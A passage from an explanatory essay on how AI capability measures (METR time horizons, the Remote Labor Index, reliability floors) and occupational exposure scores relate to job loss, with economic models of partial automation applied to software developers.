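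The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

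The same update included work that a computer cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This supports the idea that AI advances fastest where answers can be checked, although a couple of tasks from AI research are a small sample of the judgement people use at work.

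Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people who share METR's chart often take it as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against this reading. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people new to the project, such as freelancers or new hires, so a week-long task might take an experienced employee much less than a week. METR also expects horizons to differ widely between fields, and its tasks are tidier than most work.

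Estimates of AI time horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that no scale of AI ability has equal steps the way a temperature scale does. A steady doubling of task length therefore doesn't imply a steady loss of jobs.

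The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing replacement, because it uses projects that freelancers had completed, most of them for paying clients. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 of these projects, with an average price of about $630 and a median of $200. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

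By the arithmetic above, a client who tried Fable 5 on every project would save about $100 per project on average (0.158 × $630), assuming that it succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive ones. The evaluators capped its cost at $150 per project, though most cost less. After paying for the model and for somebody to check its results, the client would save little or nothing. A client who gave it only the kinds of project it does well would save more.

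Checking the work is also harder than it looks. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. The researchers' automated judge overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, partly because a judge has to open such files in professional software to see the problem.

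The index also shows that results from software can carry over badly to other work. METR's method assumes that work which takes people longer is harder for AI, and this holds reasonably well for code. The researchers found no such pattern on the Remote Labor Index. Models failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A forecaster cannot conclude from a one-week horizon in software that AI can do a week of an architect's work.

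Applying the 15.8 percent to programmers would be equally wrong. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the behind-the-scenes code that runs most business software, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their platform. They also left out work that involves dealing with clients. The index mostly covers visual work, where AI is weakest.

### How a high ceiling can hide a low floor

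Averages also hide what researchers call "jagged" ability: an AI that completes a week-long project may still get something trivial wrong the next day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

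For each group, the researchers used the answers to estimate a ceiling, the chance that a model gets at least one of 16 attempts right (four at each variant), and a floor, the chance that it gets all 16 right. All of the top 12 models had ceilings between 99 and 100 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best, had a floor of 92.4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 percent on a single try, compared with Astra's 97.8, but its floor was only 63 percent.

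Small error rates add up over many steps. If a worker gets each step right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all 16 steps go right only 72 percent of the time. Astra did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Concentrated errors would help a supervisor who knew where to look, but Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its near-copies, so an AI that handles one invoice correctly may still misread a similar one.

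About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning time did little to fix them. The top nine models had floors of 83 to 97 percent on text-only questions and 64 to 89 percent on questions with a picture. Programmers work mostly with text, so this weakness protects them less than it protects architects or video editors.

The pattern of errors also weakens the argument that if AI can program, it can do other work. People did worst on the logic questions, which the models almost always got right, while the models did poorly at counting objects, which people found easy. Across 19 types of question, human and AI accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). The researchers had picked questions that at least one model got wrong, which may exaggerate the pattern. Still, if tasks that are hard for people can be easy for AI, and the reverse, then the fact that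 people find programming hard is poor evidence that AI will do other work well.

The test doesn't show that people are more reliable. Working alone without tools, people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions in the final set correctly, a lower score than the top five models got on a single try across all the variants. The researchers did not ask people to repeat the questions, so nobody knows what the human floor would be. But companies have had a long time to learn where people make mistakes, and they have added code review and second signatures to catch them. They know much less about where an AI will make mistakes, so a cautious company checks nearly everything it produces. In the dental software example, that keeps the company in the column with heavy checking, where all ten developers still have work. A model with a higher floor could move the company to the column with light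 checking, even if the model couldn't solve any harder problems.

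## What do measures of exposure to AI say about job loss?

Direct tests of AI, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, cover only a small part of the economy. Economists who want a figure for every occupation instead have people or AI models go through a list of each occupation's tasks and judge which ones AI could speed up or do. They turn these judgements into a score, called the occupation's exposure to AI. Many headlines about how many jobs AI threatens are based on these scores.

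The list of tasks usually comes from O\*NET, the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. Version 30.2 has 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, according to Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi's *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026). Each task is a short sentence. For example, computer systems engineers monitor systems to detect problems, online merchants e-mail customers to confirm a shipment, and acute care nurses operate ventilators. O\*NET marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and the Labor Department asks workers how often they do each one, so researchers can give more weight to the tasks workers do most often. But the department resurveys occupations on a rolling five-year cycle, according to Wang, Wei and Wang's *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), so some task lists may describe work as it was before coding agents.

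### Why one estimate was 47 percent and another 9

The best-known estimate predates today's AI. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47 percent of American workers were in high-risk occupations, meaning those with a probability above 70 percent that computers could take them over. Frey and Osborne argued that machines could already learn almost any task for which there was enough data, unless it involved one of three "engineering bottlenecks", which were creativity, social intelligence, and handling irregular objects in cluttered places. Experts judged a sample of the 702 occupations in the study, and a statistical model extended their judgements to the rest.

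*The Future of Employment* already predicted that "even the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable", because algorithms trained on large collections of code would learn to write programs from a person's specification. Coding agents now do roughly what it described.

Three years later, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept Frey and Osborne's assessment of the technology but changed the unit from the occupation to the individual job. They did it in four steps:

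1. They took an international survey in which individual workers report what they do at work.
2. They estimated how those reported activities relate to the scores that Frey and Osborne had given to occupations.
3. They used that relationship to give every worker in the survey a separate score.
4. They counted the workers whose own score was above 70 percent.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. "The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" (2016) put the figure at 9 percent, which was also the average for the 21 countries it covered. The later estimate is lower because it accounts for differences in what people in the same occupation do. Many workers in "high-risk" occupations spend part of their time on work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face.

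Scoring individual jobs instead of whole occupations can greatly reduce the number of workers counted as high risk. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 bookkeepers and a score of 72 percent. Scoring by occupation puts all 1,000 at high risk. Scored individually, the 200 who only enter figures get 96 percent, and the 800 who also deal with clients get 66 percent. The average is still 72 percent, but only 200 people are now at high risk. A fall from 47 to 9 percent can therefore happen even if nobody changes their mind about what machines can do. Workers outside the 9 percent may also have reason to worry, since a job scored at 66 percent is hardly safe.

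Frey and Osborne's scores transferred poorly to other countries for the same reason. Other researchers used them to estimate that 35 percent of jobs in Finland and 59 percent in Germany were at high risk of automation. Arntz and colleagues explain that this method assumes an occupation carries the same risk everywhere, so the estimates could differ only because the share of workers in each occupation differed between countries.

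Arntz and colleagues also warned against treating even their lower figure as a forecast of job losses. Companies adopt new technology slowly, for economic, legal and social reasons. Workers can switch to other tasks when a machine takes over some of theirs. New technology also creates jobs, in making it and in the companies that become more competitive by using it.

### The forecast for accountants

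In 2013, Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 94 percent for accountants and auditors and 98 percent for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Silicon Continent reports that the US now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, with median pay of $81,680, and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 5 percent by 2034, faster than the average occupation. Although the two scores were almost the same, the bureau expects the number of clerks, whom it counts separately, to shrink by 6 percent.

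Silicon Continent attributes the difference to how easily each job's tasks can be separated. A company can have software record its transactions without losing much else. An accountant also works out how tax law applies to a particular client, signs the audit that a bank will rely on, and is legally responsible for it, and these duties are hard to separate from the rest of the job.

In 2013, Frey and Osborne were estimating what computers would be able to do in the next decade or two, not how many accountants would have jobs, and two decades have not quite passed. The growth figures are also forecasts. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, observe that the government's occupational projections have usually got the direction right but added little to extending past trends. They also cite an earlier list of jobs that companies could move abroad, which covered about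 a quarter of US jobs. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily, and accountants have so far fit the same pattern.

### Scoring tasks for language models

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the scores that most research on AI and jobs now uses. The team, mostly from OpenAI, asked one question about each task in O\*NET: would access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, cut the time a person needs by at least half, with no loss of quality? Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. There are three possible answers:

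- E0: AI would save little or no time, or the quality would suffer.
- E1: the language model alone would halve the time.
- E2: the model alone would not, but additional software built on top of it could.

The team then combined these labels into three scores for each occupation. The lowest counts only E1 tasks. The middle one also counts each E2 task as half a task, because somebody still has to invest in building and installing the software. The highest counts E1 and E2 tasks equally.

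An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of them E1, four E2 and two E0, would have scores of 4/10, (4 + 0.5 × 4)/10 and (4 + 4)/10. The table shows these scores alongside the US results, which are based on human ratings.

| Score | Ten-task occupation | Average US occupation | US workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 3% |
| E1 + 0.5 × E2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 19% |
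| E1 + E2 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 49% |

So the same occupation can be 40 or 80 percent exposed, depending on how much credit the researcher gives to software that may not exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues also counted core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones, so if the two E0 tasks in the example are core and the other eight supplemental, the total weight rises to 12 and the scores fall to about 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67.

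The most quoted results, which use the middle score, are that 80 percent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19 percent have at least half exposed. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when companies would adopt the technology, and their definition of exposure deliberately leaves open whether AI helps a person do a task or does it in their place. Exposure was higher in occupations that depend on programming and writing, and lower in those that depend on science and critical thinking.

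### How much depends on who does the rating

The 2023 team had both people and GPT-4 rate each task. The two agreed 81 percent of the time on whether a task was E1, but chance alone would produce about 75 percent agreement, because both put only about one task in seven in E1. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when E2 tasks counted too, and agreement was better still on whole occupations, where disagreements about single tasks partly cancel out.

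Newer models still disagree about how exposed jobs are to AI. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the 2023 instructions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 depending on the model. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. If better AI were the only thing that had changed since 2023, the scores from three models of roughly the same generation should have changed by similar amounts.

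To make the ratings more reliable, Mouchel and colleagues gave seven AI models recent news and research about each task, along with facts about the workplace. They had each model split the task into parts and rate it by the part that takes the most time. Some occupations' scores changed a lot from 2023, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86.

Mouchel and colleagues also varied the half weight on E2 tasks. Using the 2023 ratings, 5.5 million Americans work in occupations that are more than half exposed if E2 tasks count for nothing, 36.2 million if they count half, and 74.1 million if they count in full. Using one version of the researchers' own ratings, which they adjusted towards observed use of Claude, the corresponding figures are 8.6 million, 30.1 million and 45 million. Whether exposure has gone up or down since 2023 therefore depends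 on the weight, and they conclude that no data can show which weight is right.

In 2023 a language model could write a function, but it needed extra software to open a company's code, run the tests and fix what failed. Tasks that need extra software are classed as E2 and given half weight. That made sense while such software was only a possibility, but programmers now have it in the form of coding agents, so the half weight understates what AI can do in programming. It may still be too high for occupations where nobody has built the equivalent.

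Jobs change over time, as AI models do. Wang and colleagues scored the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025, instead of using one fixed task list per occupation. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, about half of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs, and another 39 percent came from changes in the tasks listed for the same kind of job. A fixed score for each occupation would miss these changes in tasks. The advertisements show what employers ask for, which may differ from what workers do.

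### Measuring what people use AI for

Scores based on what AI could do tend to cover more tasks than people use it for. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of Claude doing it. Massenkoff and McCrory, who work at Anthropic, used records of conversations with Claude to build a measure they call observed exposure.

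A task counts only if it has an Eloundou score of at least 0.5 and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gets full weight if people have Claude do the whole task, and half if they use Claude to help them do it themselves. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Suppose workers in the ten-task occupation regularly use Claude for five of their eight exposed tasks, having it do two of them entirely and help with the other three. If all ten tasks take the same time, observed exposure is (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/10, or 0.35, compared with 0.6 on the middle theoretical score.

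In March 2026, computer and mathematical occupations had a theoretical score of 94 percent but an observed exposure of only 33 percent. Computer programmers, whom the statistics count separately from software developers, had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers had 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had an observed exposure of zero.

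For every additional 10 points of observed exposure, an occupation's growth through 2034, as projected by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is on average 0.6 percentage points lower. The theoretical score alone has no such relationship with the projections. This is modest support for using observed exposure to predict job loss, because it shows only that the measure agrees with one set of forecasts.

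The measure has two weaknesses. First, it is partly made from the score it is supposed to improve on. Tasks that the 2023 raters labelled E0 cannot count toward the measure, however often people use Claude for them, and about 3 percent of Claude use is for such tasks. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, concludes that a hybrid score of this kind cannot be independent evidence of adoption.

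The other weakness is that Claude's users are not typical of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business use, but only 3.4 percent of US employment. They rebuilt the measure with conversation data from different sources and kept everything else the same. Switching from Anthropic's consumer data to its business data reversed the sign of the estimated link between exposure and employment. When they reweighted the Anthropic data to match the workforce, the estimate shrank by 93 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. With data from Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, it shrank by 42 percent and remained statistically significant.

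One AI company's conversation records also miss lawyers who use a specialised legal product and anyone who uses a competitor's model. They are an especially poor guide to displacement, because a worker who has lost a job to AI has no more work conversations to record. Yin and Ogut argue that such data are better evidence of AI helping its current users than of AI replacing workers.

### Does exposure predict who uses AI?

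A survey of workers avoids relying on one company's customers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke 2026) uses face-to-face interviews from 2024 with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Overall, 12 percent used generative AI at work. The share was 1.5 percent in the least exposed fifth of the workforce and nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth.

Exposure is a good guide to where AI use is concentrated but a weak guide to whether a particular worker uses it. Even in the most exposed fifth, three out of four people were not using AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure went with a 10-point rise in the chance of using AI, or about 5 points when Henseke compared people with similar skills, computer use, employers and industries. Exposed workers were more likely to use AI if they had a degree, did more analytical work, or had a say in how their workplace was run. In Romania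 and Portugal, workers in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI.

People who used AI were 13 percentage points more likely than others to report that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to report that it had created new ones. But workers whose jobs were already changing may have been the first to try AI. After accounting for differences between occupations and countries, Henseke found no clear effect of AI on tasks. The interviews took place early in AI's adoption, before coding agents were in wide use. In the US, the share of workers using generative AI rose from 26 percent in late 2024 to 43 percent in early 2026.

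### Karpathy's chart

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, published an interactive ranking of major US occupations by their exposure to AI. He called it a "vibe-coded" weekend project, meaning that AI had written the program from his instructions. It spread quickly on X, where many people took it as a forecast of which jobs would disappear. Karpathy then explained, as Imas recounts in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, that the scores were an AI model's quick estimate of how digital each job was, and that he had never meant them as a serious prediction of which occupations would shrink. The project's website already carried that warning, but few people on X had paid attention.

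Imas thinks that people who hear that a job is "80 percent exposed" imagine 80 percent of the job vanishing. The ten-task occupation, which scores 0.8 if E2 tasks count in full, could lose much less. If each task takes four hours of a 40-hour week, the eight exposed tasks take 32 hours. If AI exactly halves the time for each, they take 16 hours, and the person still has 24 hours of work, or 60 percent of the week. AI could save more than half the time on some tasks, but the label doesn't distinguish them. This calculation also assumes that speeding up one task leaves the others unchanged, which Imas considers almost certainly wrong for most real jobs.

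Specialists make a similar mistake. In their lecture slides, *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) write that economists "habitually equate" exposure with job loss, and cite two occupations in which technology took over part of the work with opposite results. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of taxi drivers in the US roughly tripled while their pay fell relative to other workers'. The number of proofreaders fell by 43 percent over the same years, but those who remained were relatively better paid than proofreaders had been in 1980. Their explanation is that navigation software removed the part of taxi driving that required expert knowledge, which let many more people do the job, while spell-checkers removed the easy part of proofreading. Counting the tasks each occupation lost would not have revealed this difference.

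Exposure scores carry some information about job loss when researchers combine them. Lund and colleagues report a 2025 analysis by Frank and others of a decade of such measures. The scores were only weakly related to one another, some pointed in opposite directions, and none predicted an occupation's risk of unemployment well by itself. A combination of five explained about 30 percent of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations. Education, skills and region already explained some of that, and adding the scores to them explained another 18 percentage points.

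## What happens to a worker when AI does part of the job?

In several recent economic models, the effect of automating part of a job depends on what the worker does with the time she gains, whether her employer can split the job, how much skill the remaining work takes, and where the automated tasks fall in the sequence. One worker can therefore get a raise while another with the same exposure score loses her job. Economists who use exposure scores to forecast job losses usually leave out these differences. They add up the exposed tasks, as if a machine could take over one task without changing the others.

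Software is a good place to try these models out. Narayanan and Kapoor divide a developer's work into three layers, which developers move between all day: deciding (framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning it), executing (designing and writing the software) and delivering (testing it, fitting it into the running system and maintaining it). In June 2026 they compared the layers to a sandwich in which AI has squashed the filling, executing, and left the bread, deciding and delivering, much as it was. By July, according to Fortune (2026), Narayanan was showing audiences a hamburger whose meat has shrunk to a sliver while both halves of the bun have swollen. In the sandwich, AI gives developers spare time, but in the hamburger, deciding and delivering have already used up some of it.

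### When one bad task spoils the product

A faulty rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer borrowed the name in 1993 for production in which every step has to go right. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to one person's job. The value of what the worker produces is the quality of all n tasks multiplied together:

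Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Imas goes through the algebra. A worker with skill a who spends t hours on a task does it with quality a × t. If she has h hours and n equally important tasks, she gives each one h/n hours, and her output is (a × h/n)^n. Suppose machines then do k of the tasks, each with quality θ. She spreads the same h hours over the remaining n − k tasks, and output becomes

Y = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

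Suppose a worker with a skill of 1 has ten hours for ten tasks. She spends an hour on each and does each at a quality of 1, so output is also 1. Her employer then automates five tasks. She now has two hours for each of the other five and does them twice as well, so output is θ^5 × 2^5, or 32θ^5, where θ is the quality of the machines' work. If the machines are as good as she was (θ = 1), output is 32 times what it used to be. Output rises whenever θ is above 0.5, so it can rise even if the machines do their five tasks noticeably worse than she did. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

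By the same arithmetic, Amodei's remark that people who keep 10 percent of their job become about ten times as productive holds only if the machines match the worker's old quality. With nine of the ten tasks automated, output is 10θ^9 times the original. At θ = 0.9 that is less than a fourfold gain, and below about 0.77 the worker would produce more by doing everything herself. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, points out that lawyers with 90 percent of their work automated might also have less legal work to do, in which case fewer would be needed.

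Automating one task changes the value of automating the next, so companies may adopt tools in batches. Suppose each machine is as good as the worker was and costs the equivalent of 2 units of output. Automating one task raises output from 1 to 2.6, a gain of 1.6, which is less than the machine costs. Automating five raises output to 32 and costs 10. A company could reasonably ignore each tool for years and then buy five together. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that adding up exposed tasks overstates displacement when tasks depend on one another. They find that a worker's income can rise after partial automation, because her remaining tasks limit the value of everything the machines do.

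A 32-fold gain is suspiciously large. It depends on multiplying the qualities of the tasks. If they were added instead, output in the same example would rise from 10 to 10 + 5θ, a 50% gain when θ is 1. The 32-fold gain also depends on three assumptions about time: that doubling the hours spent on a task doubles its quality, that the worker can move every freed hour to another task, and that nobody has to check the machines' work. The table changes one of these at a time.

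| Change to the example | Output after automating five tasks | Machine quality needed for a gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32θ^5 | 0.5 |
| Each automated task needs half an hour of checking | 7.6θ^5 | 0.67 |
| Quality rises with the square root of time | 5.7θ^5 | 0.71 |
| The worker cannot use the freed time on other tasks | θ^5 | 1 |

Most economic models of jobs let workers shift effort between tasks without limit, according to *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026). A developer probably cannot do this, because she may be waiting for a customer to answer or may be tired. Narayanan and Kapoor report that supervising agents leaves Willison mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

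Multiplication fits software fairly well, since a beautifully designed program with a security hole is a bad program. In the recorded sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, code that users accepted without supervising the agent introduced vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The exact ratio may not hold for other developers, but it shows the difficulty with θ. Unchecked code is weak on security, where one failure ruins the product, and checking it uses up the hours that the model counts as free. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes this happening in a team at Google, where the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. In the dental example with heavy checking, the agents save 100 hours of writing a week and checking takes all 100, leaving no time to focus on anything else.

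### Jobs that come apart and jobs that don't

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker keeps her remaining tasks, but an employer might prefer to split the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) studies that choice in a model with two tasks. AI can help a person with one task inside the job, or do that task alone while a person does the other. When separating the tasks costs little, the job is a "weak bundle". AI takes over one task, the job narrows, and employment falls if customers buy little more at the lower price. When separating them costs a lot, the job is a "strong bundle". The worker uses AI but still sells the whole service, and she keeps a larger share of what the customer pays.

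Garicano's essay for Silicon Continent uses travel agents as an example of a job that lost the tasks that were easy to separate from it. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment of travel agents is now more than 60 percent below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who stayed moved to expensive, personalised trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Some of that rise may have occurred only because the worst-paid agents left.

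Garicano names three things that hold a bundle together, and software has each to a different degree. One is unpredictable demand. A routine call about a fault can turn into a dispute over the account, and passing the customer back and forth between AI and a person is costly. A leading Chinese customer service company that had used its own specialised model for two years still kept human agents for this reason. The difficult cases can also take up most of the time. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining ones cost more than average. If AI handles 90 percent of calls but the other 10 percent take half of the staff's hours, the company saves at most half of its staff hours.

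Bug reports are just as unpredictable, since the cause may be a typo or a design flaw. But an AI agent can try every bug first and pass the ones it can't fix to a developer, without keeping a customer on the phone. Unpredictability therefore protects developers less than it protects people who answer customer calls.

Jobs also hold together because doing one task can make a person better at the next. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, yet radiology is among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels, according to notes on a talk published by Princeton. Similarly, developers used to learn how a system worked by writing it, and they need that knowledge to decide what to change and to judge the agent's work. In the recorded sessions, people asked agents to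 explain existing code more often than to write new code (19 percent of requests versus 13 percent). This suggests that the knowledge still matters, but that AI can provide some of it.

Garicano's remaining reason is that joint work is hard to measure. If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and something goes wrong, banks and regulators want to know who is responsible, but it is hard to tell whose contribution was at fault. Software companies have the same problem when a release breaks. But for decades they have separated coding from the rest of the work by giving finished specifications to computer programmers, so the link between executing and the other two layers was never very strong. The link between deciding and delivering looks stronger, because the person who knows what the customer wanted can best judge whether the program does it.

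Companies can also redraw jobs in other ways. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that a machine with standardised interfaces splits a job, while one that needs the worker's knowledge of the context can widen it. AI that only makes it easier to pick up where somebody else left off can regroup tasks without automating any of them, a possibility that *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) also raises for freelancers. Gans also shows that a strong bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert one that included the automated task. For example, a senior developer who once gave small fixes to a junior colleague may now give them to an agent, so she keeps her job but the company hires one fewer graduate.

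### Whether the hard part or the easy part goes

The contrast between taxi drivers and proofreaders comes from a model that Autor and Thompson published in 2025. They assume that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines do not do, and that people differ in expertise along a single scale. If a machine takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is more demanding, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more.

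They test this on two occupations that look equally exposed to computers. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices. Computers could do most of these tasks. Accounting clerks were left mainly with solving problems and making decisions, while inventory clerks were left mainly with counting, stocking and weighing.

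| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, pay rose 39 percent in the occupation that lost almost a third of its workers, and fell 13 percent for stock clerks, whose number nearly tripled. Online shopping may have increased the demand for stock clerks, but higher demand alone would have raised their pay. When a job becomes easier to enter, one expects more people to do it for lower pay.

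The case of accounting clerks is less clear. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employers may have needed fewer of them because each did more work and customers wanted only so much bookkeeping. Their model rules this out by assuming that purchases rise more than proportionally when the price falls. Average pay could also have gone up because the lowest-paid clerks left.

The same pattern appears across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson compared task lists from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. They measured the expertise a task required by how rare and field-specific the words in its description were. In occupations whose tasks became more expert, pay rose and employment fell relative to the rest of the economy. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment falling in occupations that lost tasks and rising in those that gained them.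 The share of a job's tasks exposed to AI is therefore informative, but it leaves out which tasks are exposed.

For programmers, the outcome depends on whether writing code was the expert part of the job. It seems not to have been, because software developers, who also decide what to build and deliver it, earn more than programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the main barrier is judgement rather than syntax. They recall that enthusiasts for FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL expected everyone to become a programmer, which never happened. If AI is removing the simpler part of the job, Autor and Thompson's model predicts better pay for fewer developers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect more developers. If the need for judgement does limit who can do the job, the number of developers can rise only if demand for software grows enough to outweigh that limit. If agents become good at the judgement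 too, dental clinics might build their own appointment software. More people would then make software for less pay, though official statistics might not count them as developers.

### Why neighbouring tasks go together

O\*NET lists an occupation's tasks but not the order in which people do them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the order affects which tasks AI takes over. It describes work as a sequence of steps that must all be completed. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain. It passes each result straight to the next step, and the person checks only the last one. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. She can ask AI for the report and let it find and analyse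 the data on the way.

Checking takes about the same time however many steps AI does in a row, so a longer chain needs less checking per step. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person 10 minutes, and checking AI's result takes 15 minutes. Giving AI a single step isn't worthwhile even if it never fails, because the check takes longer than the step. But suppose AI does all ten steps, succeeds at each one 90 percent of the time, and starts over whenever the check finds a failure. The whole chain succeeds 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), so the expected checking time is 15/0.35, or 43 minutes, compared with 100 minutes of work by hand.

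In this example, raising the success rate per step from 50 to 75 percent changes nothing, because no chain of any length saves time at either rate. Chains start to save time at a rate somewhat below 80 percent, and the savings grow quickly as the rate rises further. Better AI can therefore have almost no effect on a workplace for years and then reorganise it suddenly. The lack of change so far is weak evidence about the effect the next model will have.

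The position of the exposed steps matters as much as their number. If AI can do five of the ten steps and they are adjacent, chaining them replaces 50 minutes of work with about 25 minutes of checking. If AI can do only every other step, there is nothing to chain and AI saves no time. An exposure score would be 50 percent in both cases.

Demirer and colleagues tested these predictions by combining the Eloundou ratings with Anthropic's records of what people have Claude do. They took the order of steps from business processes documented by practitioners and, for O\*NET occupations, from an AI model. Steps that AI performs tend to come in unbroken runs. Among similar steps, AI is more likely to perform those whose neighbours it also performs, and it does a smaller share of the work in workflows where the exposed steps are scattered. The results held when the researchers varied how they generated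 the order. But workers who use AI for one step may simply be more inclined to use it for the next, and Claude's users are not typical of the workforce.

Coding agents chain many steps together before anybody looks at the result, whereas autocomplete tools offered a few lines at a time and the programmer looked at every suggestion. The model's assumption that checking takes a constant amount of time is wrong for software, since a reviewer who has to understand the change needs longer for 2,000 lines than for 20. If checking took 15 minutes per step in the example, chaining would save nothing. Automated tests can check long chains with little extra work, so agents should advance furthest where good tests exist and slow down where somebody has to read the code.

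The model also does not specify who does the checking. Demirer and colleagues write that a company might hire one person, possibly less skilled, to check work that many people used to do. They do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. By reducing the skill that tasks require, AI makes it cheaper to give one person many tasks, but it can also make it cheaper to divide the work.

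### Jobs with few tasks

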